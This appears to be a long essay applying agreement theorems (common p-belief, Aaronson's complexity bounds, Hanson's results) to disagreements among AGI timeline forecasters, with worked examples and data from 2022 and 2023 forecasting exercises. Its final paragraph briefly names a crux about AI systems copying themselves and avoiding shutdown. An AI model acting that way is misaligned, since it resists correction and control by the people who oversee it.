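Monderer and Samet proved that if two people share a prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman's *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996) halved this limit to 1 − p and showed that no tighter one holds in general. If Alice gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and Bob gives it 10%, p can be at most 0.75 under the older limit and 0.5 under Neeman's.

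Neeman used an example with three states to prove that the limit is the best possible. In a version that produces Alice's and Bob's numbers, there are thirty equally likely states in three groups of ten. AGI arrives by 2030 in all ten states of group one, in two states of group two and in no state of group three. Alice has learned only whether the state is in group three, and Bob only whether it is in group one. The true state is in group two. Alice is left with groups one and two, so she says 12/20, or 60%. Bob is left with groups two and three, so he says 2/20, or 10%.

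Alice thinks Bob's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 100%, since he would be certain of AGI in group one. Bob thinks Alice's is equally likely to be 60% or 0%. Their forecasts are common p-belief for p = 0.5 but no higher, and they differ by exactly 50 points. When they share their forecasts, Alice hears 10% and rules out group one, while Bob hears 60% and rules out group three. Both then move to 20%, which is below the 35% midpoint of their original forecasts.

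The proof of the limit is another piece of averaging.

1. Take the evident event that makes the numbers common p-belief. Let A be all the states in which Alice p-believes this event, and let B be all those in which Bob does.
2. Alice gives the same number throughout A, so her number is the probability of AGI given A. Likewise, Bob's is the probability of AGI given B.
3. The overlap of A and B makes up a share of at least p of each set.
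4. Let x be the probability of AGI in the overlap. AGI could be impossible or certain in the rest of A, so Alice's number lies between px and px + (1 − p). Bob's lies in the same interval, which has length 1 − p.

The arithmetic also gives a limit that involves no beliefs about beliefs. Let A now be all the states in which Alice says 60%, and B all those in which Bob says 10%. Then p can be the smaller of two probabilities under the prior: that Bob says 10% given that Alice says 60%, and that Alice says 60% given that Bob says 10%. The gap is still at most 1 − p. Since the gap here is 50 points, p is at most one half. Two people with a common prior might occasionally be at 60% and 10%, but at least one of those forecasts must occur without the other at least half the time.

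*Common $p$-Belief with Plausibility Measures* generalises Neeman's theorem to several other ways of representing degrees of belief, so forecasters cannot avoid the problem simply by denying that their beliefs are precise probabilities.

### How sure the forecasters would have to be

The value of p can be lower than each person's certainty about the other's number. In the four-state example, Alice and Bob were each certain of the other's number before either spoke, but the numbers were common p-belief only up to p = 2/3, because Bob assigned probability 1/3 to a state in which Alice could not have known what he would say. The limit therefore allowed their numbers to differ by up to 1/3, and they actually differed by 1/6.

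Even a long exchange of messages may not bring people close to common knowledge. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* describe the economist Ariel Rubinstein's email game, in which one computer sends some news, the other confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. If 5% of messages are lost, someone waiting for a reply knows that either their own message or the reply was lost, and these are almost equally likely. The chance that their message arrived is 0.95/1.95, or about 49%. However many confirmations have gone through, the news is never common p-belief for any p above that.

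A single message with no confirmation comes closer to common knowledge. If the sender expects no reply, silence is not evidence that the message was lost, so the sender is 95% sure that it arrived and the news is common p-belief for p = 0.95. Publishing a forecast is more like this, because a forecaster who posts a number that colleagues almost always read doesn't need each of them to confirm reading it.

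Ordinary doubts about a forecast still leave p fairly high. Suppose that Alice gives a 5% chance that Bob has not seen her number, a 10% chance that his number is out of date and a 10% chance that he did not mean it, and that Bob has the same doubts about her. These doubts total at most 25%, so each is at least 75% sure that both numbers are current, sincere and seen. If both would be this sure whenever the numbers were in fact current, sincere and seen, the numbers are common 0.75-belief and can differ by at most 25 points. A gap of 50 points would require doubts twice as large.

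### Evidence that nobody can share

People who work at AI companies may have seen unreleased results that they cannot describe, but these results are not a good reason for an outsider who trusts their forecasts to disagree with them. Suppose that Alice works at a laboratory, shares Bob's prior and knows everything he knows, plus a secret result. She tells him that AGI by 2030 is 60% likely. Bob should now say 60% too, because AGI by 2030 has a 60% chance under every possible result that would have led her to say 60%. He does not need to know what the result was, or what Alice would have said if it had been different.

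Bob does need to know more if he has evidence that Alice lacks. Suppose both began with a prior of 30%, or odds of 3/7. Alice's evidence took her to 60%, multiplying the odds by 7/2, and Bob's took him to 10%, multiplying them by 7/27. If the two bodies of evidence are independent given whether AGI arrives, both can multiply the prior odds by the two factors to get 7/18, or a probability of 28%. They have then taken Alice's secret result fully into account without her revealing it.

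If Alice's and Bob's evidence overlaps, for instance because both have read the same published test scores, multiplying counts the scores twice. Bob would then need some idea of how much of Alice's 60% came from the laboratory result. She could tell him the forecast she would have made on public evidence alone without revealing that result.

### When the number is not trusted

A stated probability is weaker evidence if the speaker might have given it whatever they believed. Suppose Bob gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance, and Alice knows everything he knows. He thinks there is a 90% chance that she would report her real probability and a 10% chance that she would say 60% whatever she had seen, perhaps because it helps her company.

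Suppose Bob's own forecast is 10%, and he thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice is insincere and would say 60% every time. If she is sincere, she would say 60% at most one time in six, because the forecasts Bob expects from her must average 10%. When he hears 60%, he therefore compares at most 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.15 for sincerity with 0.1 for insincerity, so he is at most 60% sure that she means it. He would adopt her 60% if she is sincere and keep his 10% if she isn't, so his new forecast is at most 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%, which is at least 20 points below hers.

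| Bob's trust before he hears 60% | His trust afterwards | His new probability of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 57% |
| 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 75% | 33% | 27% |
| 50% | 14% | 17% |

The table assumes that a sincere Alice would say 60% as often as possible. If she would say it less often, Bob should trust it less. But if an insincere Alice might have picked any high number, her saying 60% is less suspicious. Either way, a given amount of distrust weakens surprising claims the most, and AGI within a few years is surprising to someone who expects it in 2050.

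Forecasters with later dates might also adjust the dates they state, for example to seem sober to colleagues. Some people may misstate their beliefs without realising it, which is more a question of whether they are honest with themselves. But someone who distrusts a forecast can still trust the reasons given for it. If Alice points to a published trend, Bob can check it whatever he thinks of her motives.

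Bob may also believe that Alice is sincere but doubt her reasoning. In one of Lederman's examples, Arnheim and Diotima share a prior that makes six states equally likely, and the event happens in states 1 and 6. Arnheim learns whether the state is among the first three or the last three, so he always says 1/3. Diotima learns whether it is one of the first two. If it is, she correctly says 1/2. If it isn't, she ought to say 1/4, but she would overestimate the chance of state 6 and say 1/2 again. Her number is the same in every state, so Arnheim learns nothing from it. If the true state is 1, both have reasoned correctly and both numbers are common knowledge, but they still disagree because Arnheim cannot rule out state 3, where Diotima would have made a mistake.

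Lederman thinks the most intuitive case is one where a person merely allows that the other may have been misled. Some such doubt surely exists between any two AGI forecasters.

The size of the disagreement depends on the size of the doubt, however. Let a be Alice's number and b be Bob's, both common knowledge. Let c and d be the chances, judged on what is common knowledge alone, that Alice and Bob respectively have conditioned the shared prior correctly on true evidence. AGI has probability a across the states in which Alice has done so, so its overall probability is at least ac. Similarly, the overall probability of no AGI is at least (1 − b)d. These two cannot add up to more than 1, which gives:

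ac + (1 − b)d ≤ 1

With a = 60% and b = 10%, the condition is 0.6c + 0.9d ≤ 1. If Alice and Bob are equally reliable, each has at most a two-thirds chance of having reasoned correctly from true evidence. If everyone agrees that Bob is sound, Alice's chance is at most one in six. Doubts about reasoning or evidence therefore allow a gap of 50 points, but only between people whose shared information leaves a good chance that one of them has gone badly wrong. That may well be true of AGI forecasters, in which case their numbers can be public and the problem is how they reached them. The limit does not cover Lederman's other counterexamples, in which people's priors are not common knowledge, or someone might know a thing without knowing that they know it.

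### Lederman's sailboat

In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) objects more radically that people may never have common knowledge of anything. He imagines two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, on a game show. The presenters show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with one that has a 300 cm mast. Both can see the boats and each other's faces. It is obvious to both that the new mast is taller than 100 cm, and this seems to be out in the open between them.

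But people do not perceive heights exactly. Lederman supposes that if the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows, it looks 3% shorter to Columba, or 291 cm tall. If it did, then for all she knew, it would look 3% shorter again to Roman, or about 282 cm. Because the presenters have explained all this in public, both players can keep repeating this reasoning. After 37 steps the height is about 97 cm. Roman and Columba therefore lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, although each of them knows it. The argument works even if each player is sure how the mast looks to himself or herself.

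Talking does not solve the problem, because the same argument applies to the volume and pitch of a voice. Lederman proceeds in small steps to the possibility that one person heard words while the other heard something like an animal noise.

A version of the argument applies to forecasts. Suppose that Alice gives AGI a probability of 60%, Bob gives it 10%, and Bob's impression of Alice's probability can be off by one percentage point because she rounds or hesitates. For all Alice knows, Bob takes her probability to be 59%. If he did, then for all he knew, it would be 58%. Each round of this reasoning lowers the figure by two points, so after 25 rounds it reaches Bob's 10%. It is therefore not common knowledge that Alice gives AGI a higher probability than Bob does, even after they have argued about it for an hour.

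Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, reply that the mast's height can still be public in a sense drawn from the philosopher David Lewis. In this sense, some shared situation gives everyone reason to believe a fact, reason to believe that the others have such reason, and so on. A person can have reason to believe something without ruling out every alternative, so Roman and Columba can have these reasons even though Lederman's chain goes through. The reply explains why the mast seems so public, but it doesn't restore Aumann's proof, which requires Alice's number to be the same in every state the chain reaches. Bozdag and Roy accept that the chain reaches states where the mast is short.

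Common p-belief is also partly vulnerable to this argument. Lederman argues that the usual reasons for thinking people have common p-belief depend on their being commonly certain of something, which his chain also rules out. Any threshold raises a related problem. If Alice's probability is at the very bottom of the range Bob is supposed to recognise, she may think it about as likely as not that his impression of it falls below that range.

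The limit on how often two given forecasts can occur together avoids these problems because it requires only a shared prior and correct conditioning, not a chain of who knows what about whom. If the forecasters misread each other's numbers by about a point, the limit changes by about a point. Lederman says that his arguments rest on demanding premises and do not prove that people never have common knowledge. He also accepts that they leave finite levels of knowledge intact, such as everyone knowing that everyone knows. On the strictest reading, his conclusion means that Aumann's third condition fails for everyone, including people who agree, so it cannot explain why some pairs of forecasters end up 50 points apart and others two.

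### How much of the gap this condition can carry

If a survey panellist and an AI Futures member have never read each other's forecasts, that alone could explain the whole gap between them. But they can easily read them, and once each has done so and knows that the other has too, the limits above begin to apply.

The 2022 tournament is harder to explain this way. After four months of discussion, the superforecasters' and experts' medians on the Bostrom question were still 25 points apart. If two people with a common prior were that far apart, their forecasts could be common p-belief only for p up to 0.75. That much doubt would be unsurprising between strangers, but it is a lot between people who have spent months arguing over the question. Most of it would have to be doubt about each other's sincerity or competence.

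The disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland is even harder to explain by a lack of common knowledge. If Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 30% chance of arriving by mid-2028, when Kokotajlo gave it 50%, their forecasts could be common p-belief only for p up to 0.8. Yet they work in the same small group, have no obvious reason to suspect each other of posturing, and have traced much of their difference to particular inputs in their shared model.

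## Whether limited time and computation explain the gap

Kokotajlo and Lifland may still be on their way to agreement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that the conversations they modeled must end in agreement, but these can be arbitrarily long, and each step takes some computation. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson examined both the length of the conversation and the amount of computation. He had expected complexity to explain why honest, rational people disagree, but his results persuaded him that it is not the main barrier and that the problem lies in the assumption of a common prior.

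### How many messages agreement takes

Aaronson requires only approximate agreement. Two people (ε, δ)-agree if their numbers are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is calculated from their shared prior, before either has seen any evidence. Suppose they take turns announcing their current number, as Alice and Bob did in the four-state example. Aaronson proved that they (ε, δ)-agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows.

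Alice and Bob would generally have to exchange about as many bits as they hold to calculate an arbitrary function of their combined knowledge, even to within a tenth. Agreeing takes less communication because they only have to match each other, and both may still be far from the truth.

The proof tracks the average square of a person's probability estimate, taken over all states and weighted by the prior. As the person learns more, the average estimate stays equal to the prior probability, but the average square rises because the possible estimates spread out towards 0 and 1.

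1. Alice announces a number, and Bob combines it with what he knows. Across all the states in which she would have said 60%, Bob's new numbers average 60%.
2. Bob's numbers are therefore Alice's plus some scatter. The average square of his numbers exceeds the average square of hers by exactly the average squared gap between them.
3. If they are still more than ε apart with probability at least δ, the average squared gap is more than δε². Each message that leaves them this far apart raises the average square by more than δε², and the same holds when Bob speaks and Alice listens.
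4. The average square cannot exceed 1, so fewer than 1/(δε²) messages can leave them that far apart.

In the four-state conversation, Alice first says 1/2 in every state, so her average square is 1/4. Bob then says 1/3 in three states and 1 in the fourth, which raises the average square to 1/3. Alice's next numbers are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 1, which raise it to 3/8. Each rise, first 1/12 and then 1/24, equals the average squared gap between the new number and the previous one. Bob's next number matches Alice's in every state, so the average square stops rising.

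The ceiling of 1 on the average square can be lowered. The probability estimates lie between 0 and 1 and average to the prior probability p, so their average square is always between p² and p. It can therefore rise by at most p − p², which is never more than 1/4. This means a quarter of Aaronson's bound is always enough.

| Largest gap allowed (ε) | Chance of a larger gap (δ) | Aaronson's bound | A quarter of it |
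|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 25% | 64 messages | 16 messages |
| 10 points | 10% | 1,000 | 250 |
| 1 point | 1% | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

Aaronson thinks that even the standard in the top row would transform public argument if any two people could reach it in an hour on a question like how much sea level will rise by 2100. Sixteen messages over the four months of the 2022 tournament is about one a week. By the end, two participants with a common prior should rarely have been 25 points apart, yet the superforecasters' and experts' medians differed by that much.

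Alice and Bob can reach agreement without exchanging exact numbers. In another version of the conversation, they imagine an onlooker who shares their prior and hears every message but has no other evidence. Each of them says only whether their number is well above the onlooker's, well below it or close to it, which takes two bits. The bound keeps the same form, but the guarantee is much weaker because the constant in the proof, which Aaronson did not try to reduce, is about 3,000.

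Aaronson constructs a deliberately slow conversation in which Alice and Bob each hold a list of facts, and each fact counts for or against the event depending on a fact in the other person's list. Alice's first number reveals her first fact. Bob can now tell which way his own first fact points, so his number moves away from hers and reveals that fact, which lets Alice interpret her second. Each message settles one disagreement and opens another of the same size, until the lists run out. As ε shrinks, the length of this conversation grows almost as fast as 1/ε², but for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the construction in the proof lasts only about 27 messages. Alice and Bob would need only one message each if they sent facts from their lists instead of numbers, blurring the later facts more and more. Forecasters do something similar when they publish their reasons along with their dates.

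Forecasters don't publish often, though. If two of them communicated only by each announcing a number twice a year, roughly the AI Futures Project's pace in 2026, they would exchange four messages a year and take four years to exchange sixteen. That could explain some of the gap between people who see only each other's headline figures, but hardly any of the gap between close colleagues.

*Agreeing to disagree politically* raises a different objection, that Aaronson's bound assumes the messages are the only new information and no longer holds if outside evidence arrives during the conversation. Evidence about AI arrives every month. However, the first step of the proof does not depend on where Bob's extra knowledge comes from. Even if he read a new result just before replying, his replies will still average 60% over the states in which Alice would have said 60%. The average squared gaps between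 each announcement and the reply to it therefore add up to at most 1/4, however much news arrives. News can reopen a gap that had closed, but this limit restricts how often. For example, two people who expected to be 50 points apart after every message would reach the limit with the first one.

The bound also covers only what Alice and Bob should expect under their shared prior. The conversation can go on much longer in some states that the prior makes unlikely, and the true state may be one of these if the prior is badly wrong about the world. Aaronson says it seems difficult to prove anything for that case. This case may be realistic for AGI, since people who formed their views before 2020 may have given very little probability to AI progressing as it has.

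### Imitating a Bayesian by sampling

A short conversation helps only if the participants can work out what to say. If a state of the world consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, a perfect Bayesian needs a prior over 2^10,000 states and has to recalculate after every message. Aaronson's agents have much more modest abilities. They can work out how likely the event is in any single state and draw random states that fit either person's evidence.

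Before the conversation starts, Alice draws a sample of states that fit her evidence. For each one, she draws states that fit what Bob would know there. For each of those, she draws states that fit what she would know there, and she continues until she has one layer for every message to come. Her opening estimate is the average over the first layer. When Bob replies, she gives more weight to the sampled states in which he would have said something close to his actual reply, and averages again.

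Sampling produces only approximate numbers, and when messages are coarse, a small error can change the message. If Alice's exact number is 49.9999% and she is supposed to say "high" from 50% upwards, she would need an enormous sample to know what to say. Aaronson therefore has everyone add a little random noise, at most ε/40, to their number before choosing a message. Two nearly equal numbers then give each message nearly the same probability, so small sampling errors hardly matter. The noise at most doubles the bound on the number of messages, to 2/(δε²). Even an observer with unlimited computing power who knew the true state and read the whole transcript could hardly tell the samplers from perfect Bayesians.

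The number of steps does not depend on how much Alice and Bob know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With ε = δ = 1/2, which only requires them to be within 50 points of each other half the time, the procedure takes more than 2^36,864 steps, a number with over 11,000 digits. Aaronson concedes that this is impractical and expects that someone could improve it. He hopes the number of steps can be reduced to some constant raised to the power 1/(δε²). If the constant were 2, the top row of the table would still take 2^64 steps, about 18 billion billion. He also notes that his agents start from scratch, drawing huge numbers of states and discarding nearly all of them because they don't fit what the other person said. Real people can probably be more direct in imagining worlds that fit a conversation.

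These figures apply to one method, and Aaronson did not prove that every method must be slow, so they don't show that people are incapable of agreeing. Nor do they show that people's reasoning is close to Bayesian in practice. His result does show that the size of a subject like AI is no obstacle in itself, since the work required is the same for two people who know ten relevant facts as for two who know ten thousand. The work depends on how closely and how reliably they want to agree.

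### Learning from outcomes

People who cannot calculate a posterior can still learn from their mistakes. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the shared prior and exact updating with a condition on past predictions. In its motivating example, a doctor and a machine learning model discuss each patient, revising their predictions in turn, and learn the outcome before starting the next case.

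The model is "conversation-calibrated" if, at every stage of the conversation, its replies are right on average for each pair of the doctor's number and the model's reply. For example, the outcome must happen in half of the cases in which the doctor said 30% and the model then replied 50%. The same condition applies to the doctor's replies. Neither has to take the rest of the conversation into account, which makes the condition much easier to meet than Bayesian updating. Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that adjusts any predictive model until it approximately satisfies the condition.

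If both parties are conversation-calibrated, over a long enough run of cases they come within ε of each other after at most 1/(δε²) rounds, in all but a fraction δ of cases. Aaronson's limit is the same, for a similar reason. In the cases where the outcome happened half the time, predicting 50% rather than 30% reduces the average squared error by 0.2², or 0.04. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so large gaps cannot last. The final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones. If the two parties only have to agree on what to do, not on a probability, the limit falls to 1/(δε) rounds. At ε = δ = 0.1, this reduces the limit from 1,000 rounds to 100.

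Bayesians with a correct prior are automatically conversation-calibrated, but so are many people who have no prior at all. That makes the condition attractive for real forecasters, but it requires many cases with known outcomes, and the question of whether AGI will arrive by 2030 will resolve only once. Forecasters get frequent feedback on nearer questions, such as when METR's time horizons will reach eight hours. A good record on such questions would be some evidence of judgement, but someone could be well calibrated a year ahead and still be wrong about how AI gets from software engineering to every other kind of work.

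A common prior also greatly reduces the communication needed to reach agreement. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) drops that assumption because AI systems cannot be expected to share a prior with everyone they deal with, and even two humans are unlikely to share one. For two agents and one question, the number of messages needed is then at most on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states. Thirty yes-or-no facts give more than a billion possible states. For agents with limited computing power who exchange noisy messages, the upper bound grows exponentially with D.

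Limited time could therefore be a serious barrier for forecasters whose priors differ. But in that case the gap comes from their priors, and the lack of time only keeps it from closing. More time might not help. Nayebi proves that the agents can, with high probability, find a common prior however far apart they start, but conditioning on evidence never changes anyone's prior. The forecasters would have to decide to adopt the common one.

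### Disagreeing about a calculation

People who try to reason as Bayesians but make calculation errors can reach different estimates even if they share a prior and all their evidence. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether such errors, combined with differences in evidence, could allow people with a common prior to knowingly disagree. *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) models people who want to be Bayesians but lack the computing power. Such a person's estimate of any quantity is what a perfect Bayesian would estimate from the same evidence, plus an error.

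Hanson gives an earlier version of the argument in his doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*. The errors can be any size and can vary in any way from state to state. As a simplified case, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 60% and Bob gives it 10%. Let M again be the set of states that common knowledge does not rule out.

1. AGI by 2030 has some probability q within M under the shared prior. A perfect Bayesian's numbers would average q over M, whether she had Alice's evidence or Bob's.
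2. Alice's average error over M is therefore 60% − q, and Bob's is 10% − q. The two errors differ by 50 points.
3. If Alice thinks her own average error is zero, she must believe that q is 60% and that Bob is 50 points too low on average.
4. Bob thinks his own average error is zero. So they disagree by 50 points about his average error.

The probability q depends only on the prior and on what is common knowledge. Anyone with enough computing power could calculate it without knowing Alice's or Bob's private evidence, and the answer would be the same in every state in M. Their disagreement about AGI therefore leads to an equally large disagreement about the result of this calculation, which private evidence cannot explain.

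Two people could disagree in this way. In one of Hanson's examples, they agree on the size of a gold coin and the price of gold, but use different approximations of π to calculate the coin's value. In another, they estimate the number of jelly beans in a jar from the same photographs. Each may know exactly how the other reached a figure and still prefer their own, although Hanson doubts that this is fully rational. His theorem implies that people who would not disagree in this way, and who meet a few simple consistency conditions, cannot knowingly disagree about facts either. For instance, they must believe that they have corrected for their own biases, and at least one of them must see what this implies about the other. The theorem tolerates small failures of each condition. Aaronson notes that it doesn't describe a conversation through which such people could reach agreement, whereas his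 sampling procedure does.

Hanson's result fits AGI forecasters fairly well, since they seem to disagree mainly about what the public evidence implies. Someone who trusts another person's calculation as much as their own has a reason to move part of the way towards it. Overcoming Bias' *A Model Disagreement* describes two people who are estimating a sum of clues and know that they make mistakes. The first sees one clue and reports an estimate, the second sees that report and a new clue, and they continue in turn. The latest report would contain everything learned so far if neither made mistakes, but it also contains their accumulated errors, so the listener has to judge how much of any change comes from a new clue and how much from a mistake.

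### Errors in forecasting models

Forecasters who build simulation models can compare their calculations more easily than people who rely on intuition. Some differences between models are errors that averaging would remove, such as those from random sampling. A simulation draws its uncertain inputs at random and runs many times, and the forecast is the share of runs in which AGI arrives by a given date. With 10,000 runs, a forecast of 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point. The standard error would reach 12.5 points only if the modeller stopped after sixteen runs. Random variation between runs therefore explains almost none of the disagreement.

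Coding mistakes, misread data and hasty guesses can produce much larger errors, but independent errors tend to cancel out across a group. Suppose every answer to the tournament's Bostrom question had been the right answer plus an independent error. For the averages of thirty superforecasters and fifteen experts to differ by 25 points, even as a two-standard-deviation fluke, the individual errors would need a standard deviation of about 40 points. The reported figures are medians, which fluctuate more than averages, so about 30 points would be enough. That is still very large for a number between 0% and 100%, so the two groups must have differed systematically.

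Errors that everyone shares don't cancel out, but they don't cause disagreement either. If all the forecasters extrapolate the same flawed measurements of time horizons, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

Extra computing, however, will not change the effect of a modeller's assumptions about how AI progress works. Consider a deliberately crude model that starts from a time horizon of 1.5 hours and counts the months until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. One modeller might assume that the horizon keeps doubling every four months. Another might assume that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, perhaps because AI speeds up AI research. They might also disagree about the required horizon, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do. Counting 2,000 hours as a year of work gives the following results.

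| Required time horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year of work | 42 months | 27 months |
| 125 years of work | 69 months | 34 months |

Each cell follows exactly from its assumptions, so the modellers could check one another's arithmetic indefinitely and still differ by up to 42 months. The assumptions also interact. Increasing the requirement from one year to 125 years delays the milestone by 28 months if progress is steady, but by only 7 months if it accelerates. Two forecasters who disagree about the requirement may therefore hardly notice that disagreement until they also disagree about acceleration.

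Averaging Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates makes little sense. The average of one year and 125 years is 63 years, or about 11 if one averages the logarithms. Either average could be a good estimate if the two were making noisy measurements of the same quantity. But if one of them is right about the facts, or if they mean different things by the requirement, a number in between may not correctly estimate anything. Averaging also would not replace Halstead's adjustment for unlisted obstacles, because every run of the model leaves those obstacles out.

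Kokotajlo and Lifland agree on the date their shared model gives for either man's inputs. But neither can show the other a calculation that produced his inputs, and some of the gap comes from intuition alone. If such intuitions are unspoken calculations from shared evidence, and the two men make independent errors of about the same size, both should move to the midpoint of their April medians, around mid-2029. To move only three months towards the other's date, either man would have to think the other's typical error is more than two and a half times his own, and they cannot both be right about that.

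## How far forecasters move after exchanging views

*Rational Dialogues* showed that almost any finite list of numbers could come from a rational conversation, so one stubborn exchange between Kokotajlo and Lifland doesn't prove that either man is irrational. A large collection of exchanges can provide stronger evidence, because when two people share a prior, the estimates one gives after hearing the other must average out to what the other said, even if individual estimates look erratic.

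### What Alice should expect Bob to say next

In an example from Aaronson, Bob says there is a 5% chance that anyone will have built useful quantum computers by 2050. Alice hears this and says 90%. In an ordinary conversation, she might hope that Bob would go up to 10% or 15% out of respect for her judgement. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his reply to be 90% on average, though he might say 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows.

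Bob's expected reply is 90%, not a number between 5% and 90%, because Alice spoke second and had already taken his 5% into account. His reply can add only the evidence that his 5% did not reveal, and on average that evidence does not change the estimate.

The proof uses the same averaging argument. Weighted by the prior, useful quantum computers arrive in 90% of the states in which Alice would have said 90%. Bob's information divides those states into cells, which doesn't change the average probability across them, so his replies average 90%.

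For Bob's replies to average 90%, he can stick to 5% no more than about 10.5% of the time, and only if he moves to 100% the rest of the time. If people in Bob's position stay put more often than that, then either they don't share Alice's prior or one of the theorem's other conditions has failed.

The average covers all the cases in which Alice would have said 90%, and she may privately know that hers is unusual. Aaronson states the result for Alice's expectation given everything she knows, which is too strong. In state 1 of the earlier four-state example, Alice says 1/2 but already knows that Bob will say 1/3. His number averages 1/2 over all four states, but Alice has ruled out state 4, where he would have said 1.

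If Alice announces this prediction, she makes it false. Suppose she says "1/2, and I expect you to say something lower." In states 3 and 4 she would have expected Bob's number to average 2/3, so she would have said "higher". So Bob learns from her remark that the state is 1 or 2, and he moves to 1/2, which is not lower than her number.

Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that if Alice and Bob have a common prior, Alice cannot reliably tell Bob whether his later estimate will be higher or lower than her present one.

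1. Let x be Alice's number, and let z be the number she expects Bob to give later. Let M be the set of states left open by what is common knowledge between Alice now and Bob then.
2. Averaged over M, x equals the probability of the event given M. Bob's later number has the same average, and so does z, because z is Alice's estimate of Bob's number.
3. The difference z − x therefore averages zero over M.
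4. If it is common knowledge that z is at least as large as x, the difference is never negative in M. Numbers that are never negative and average zero must all be zero.

If Alice commits to telling Bob whether she expects his estimate to be higher than hers, her answer becomes common knowledge between them and must be no.

Aumann's theorem describes a finished conversation, whereas Hanson's result applies at any point during one, even if Bob privately learns something new before he replies. This makes Hanson's result useful for AGI timelines, where news arrives every week, because two forecasters cannot use new events to excuse a predictable gap between their forecasts.

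*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) adds that the opinions in an alternating conversation must follow a random walk, and that in real conversations they do not. In its example, John says that a passing car is six years old and Mary says three. In a real conversation, Mary can usually predict that John's next estimate will be more than three. The equivalent for AGI forecasters is an onlooker who can reliably predict from Alice's latest probability that Bob's next one, for the same event, will be lower. Hanson thought his result easier to test than earlier ones, but still far from easy. Testing it on AGI forecasters is harder because they seldom answer each other in turn about the same event.

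### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams through four stages of discussion. They had good reasons to listen to each other, because the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Most questions were about catastrophes, but a few were about dates for AI. Hadshar gives the final medians for the probability that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

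| By | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 25 points |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 10 points |

The gap is widest in the middle, so the two groups mostly agreed that AGI would come this century and disagreed about when. Dividing the 2050 figures by the 2100 figures makes this clearer. If AGI arrives by 2100, the superforecasters' medians imply about a 27% chance that it arrives in the first half of the century, and the experts' imply about 54%. (Ratios of medians are only approximate, as with the 2026 panel.)

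For a second question, participants forecast the date of the first system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 (90% interval 2035 to 2120), and the experts' was 2046 (2029 to 2097). More people answered this question, about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts, and the medians were still 14 years apart.

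These final figures show where the two groups stood after four months of argument, but not how far apart they began, so the groups could have moved a long way towards each other before stopping. Under a common prior, though, stopping at 20.5% and 45.5% is as much of a problem as never moving.

The teams' written summaries suggest that participants understood what divided them. One team attributed the disagreement to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view", noting that AI had been around for some 75 years and had disappointed many optimists. The team also wrote that, without strong arguments to the contrary, it might be wise to defer somewhat to people who had studied the question for a long time. The final numbers therefore probably already included some deference.

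The organisers' follow-up survey, which involved no rewards or group discussion, found a similar divide. The median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2070, compared with 13% for the superforecasters. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the survey was open, which may have influenced some respondents' answers but not others'.

### The 2023 collaboration

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller exercise in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The eleven concerned participants were experts suggested by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy,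 and by people in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This closed about a fifth of the gap, almost entirely because the concerned group moved, and little of the movement seems to have come from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

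Suppose a sceptic hears a concerned participant's estimate of 20% and replies with 0.12%. If the two share a common prior, the concerned participant's next estimate should average 0.12% over all such cases. Because an estimate can't be negative, it can be 20% or more in at most 0.6% of those cases, or about one in 170. The concerned group's median was 20% after eight weeks of exchanging views.

Poor communication is unlikely to be the reason. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in follow-up surveys.

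The project's best-known figure is that resolving one question could close about 5% of the gap between sceptical and concerned participants. This is a forecast about 2030, not a measured effect of the debate. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. Each person estimated how likely an event was, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened and if it didn't. From those answers the institute calculated how far apart a sceptic and a concerned participant would expect to be once the question resolved. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Resolving that question would reduce the median pair's expected gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

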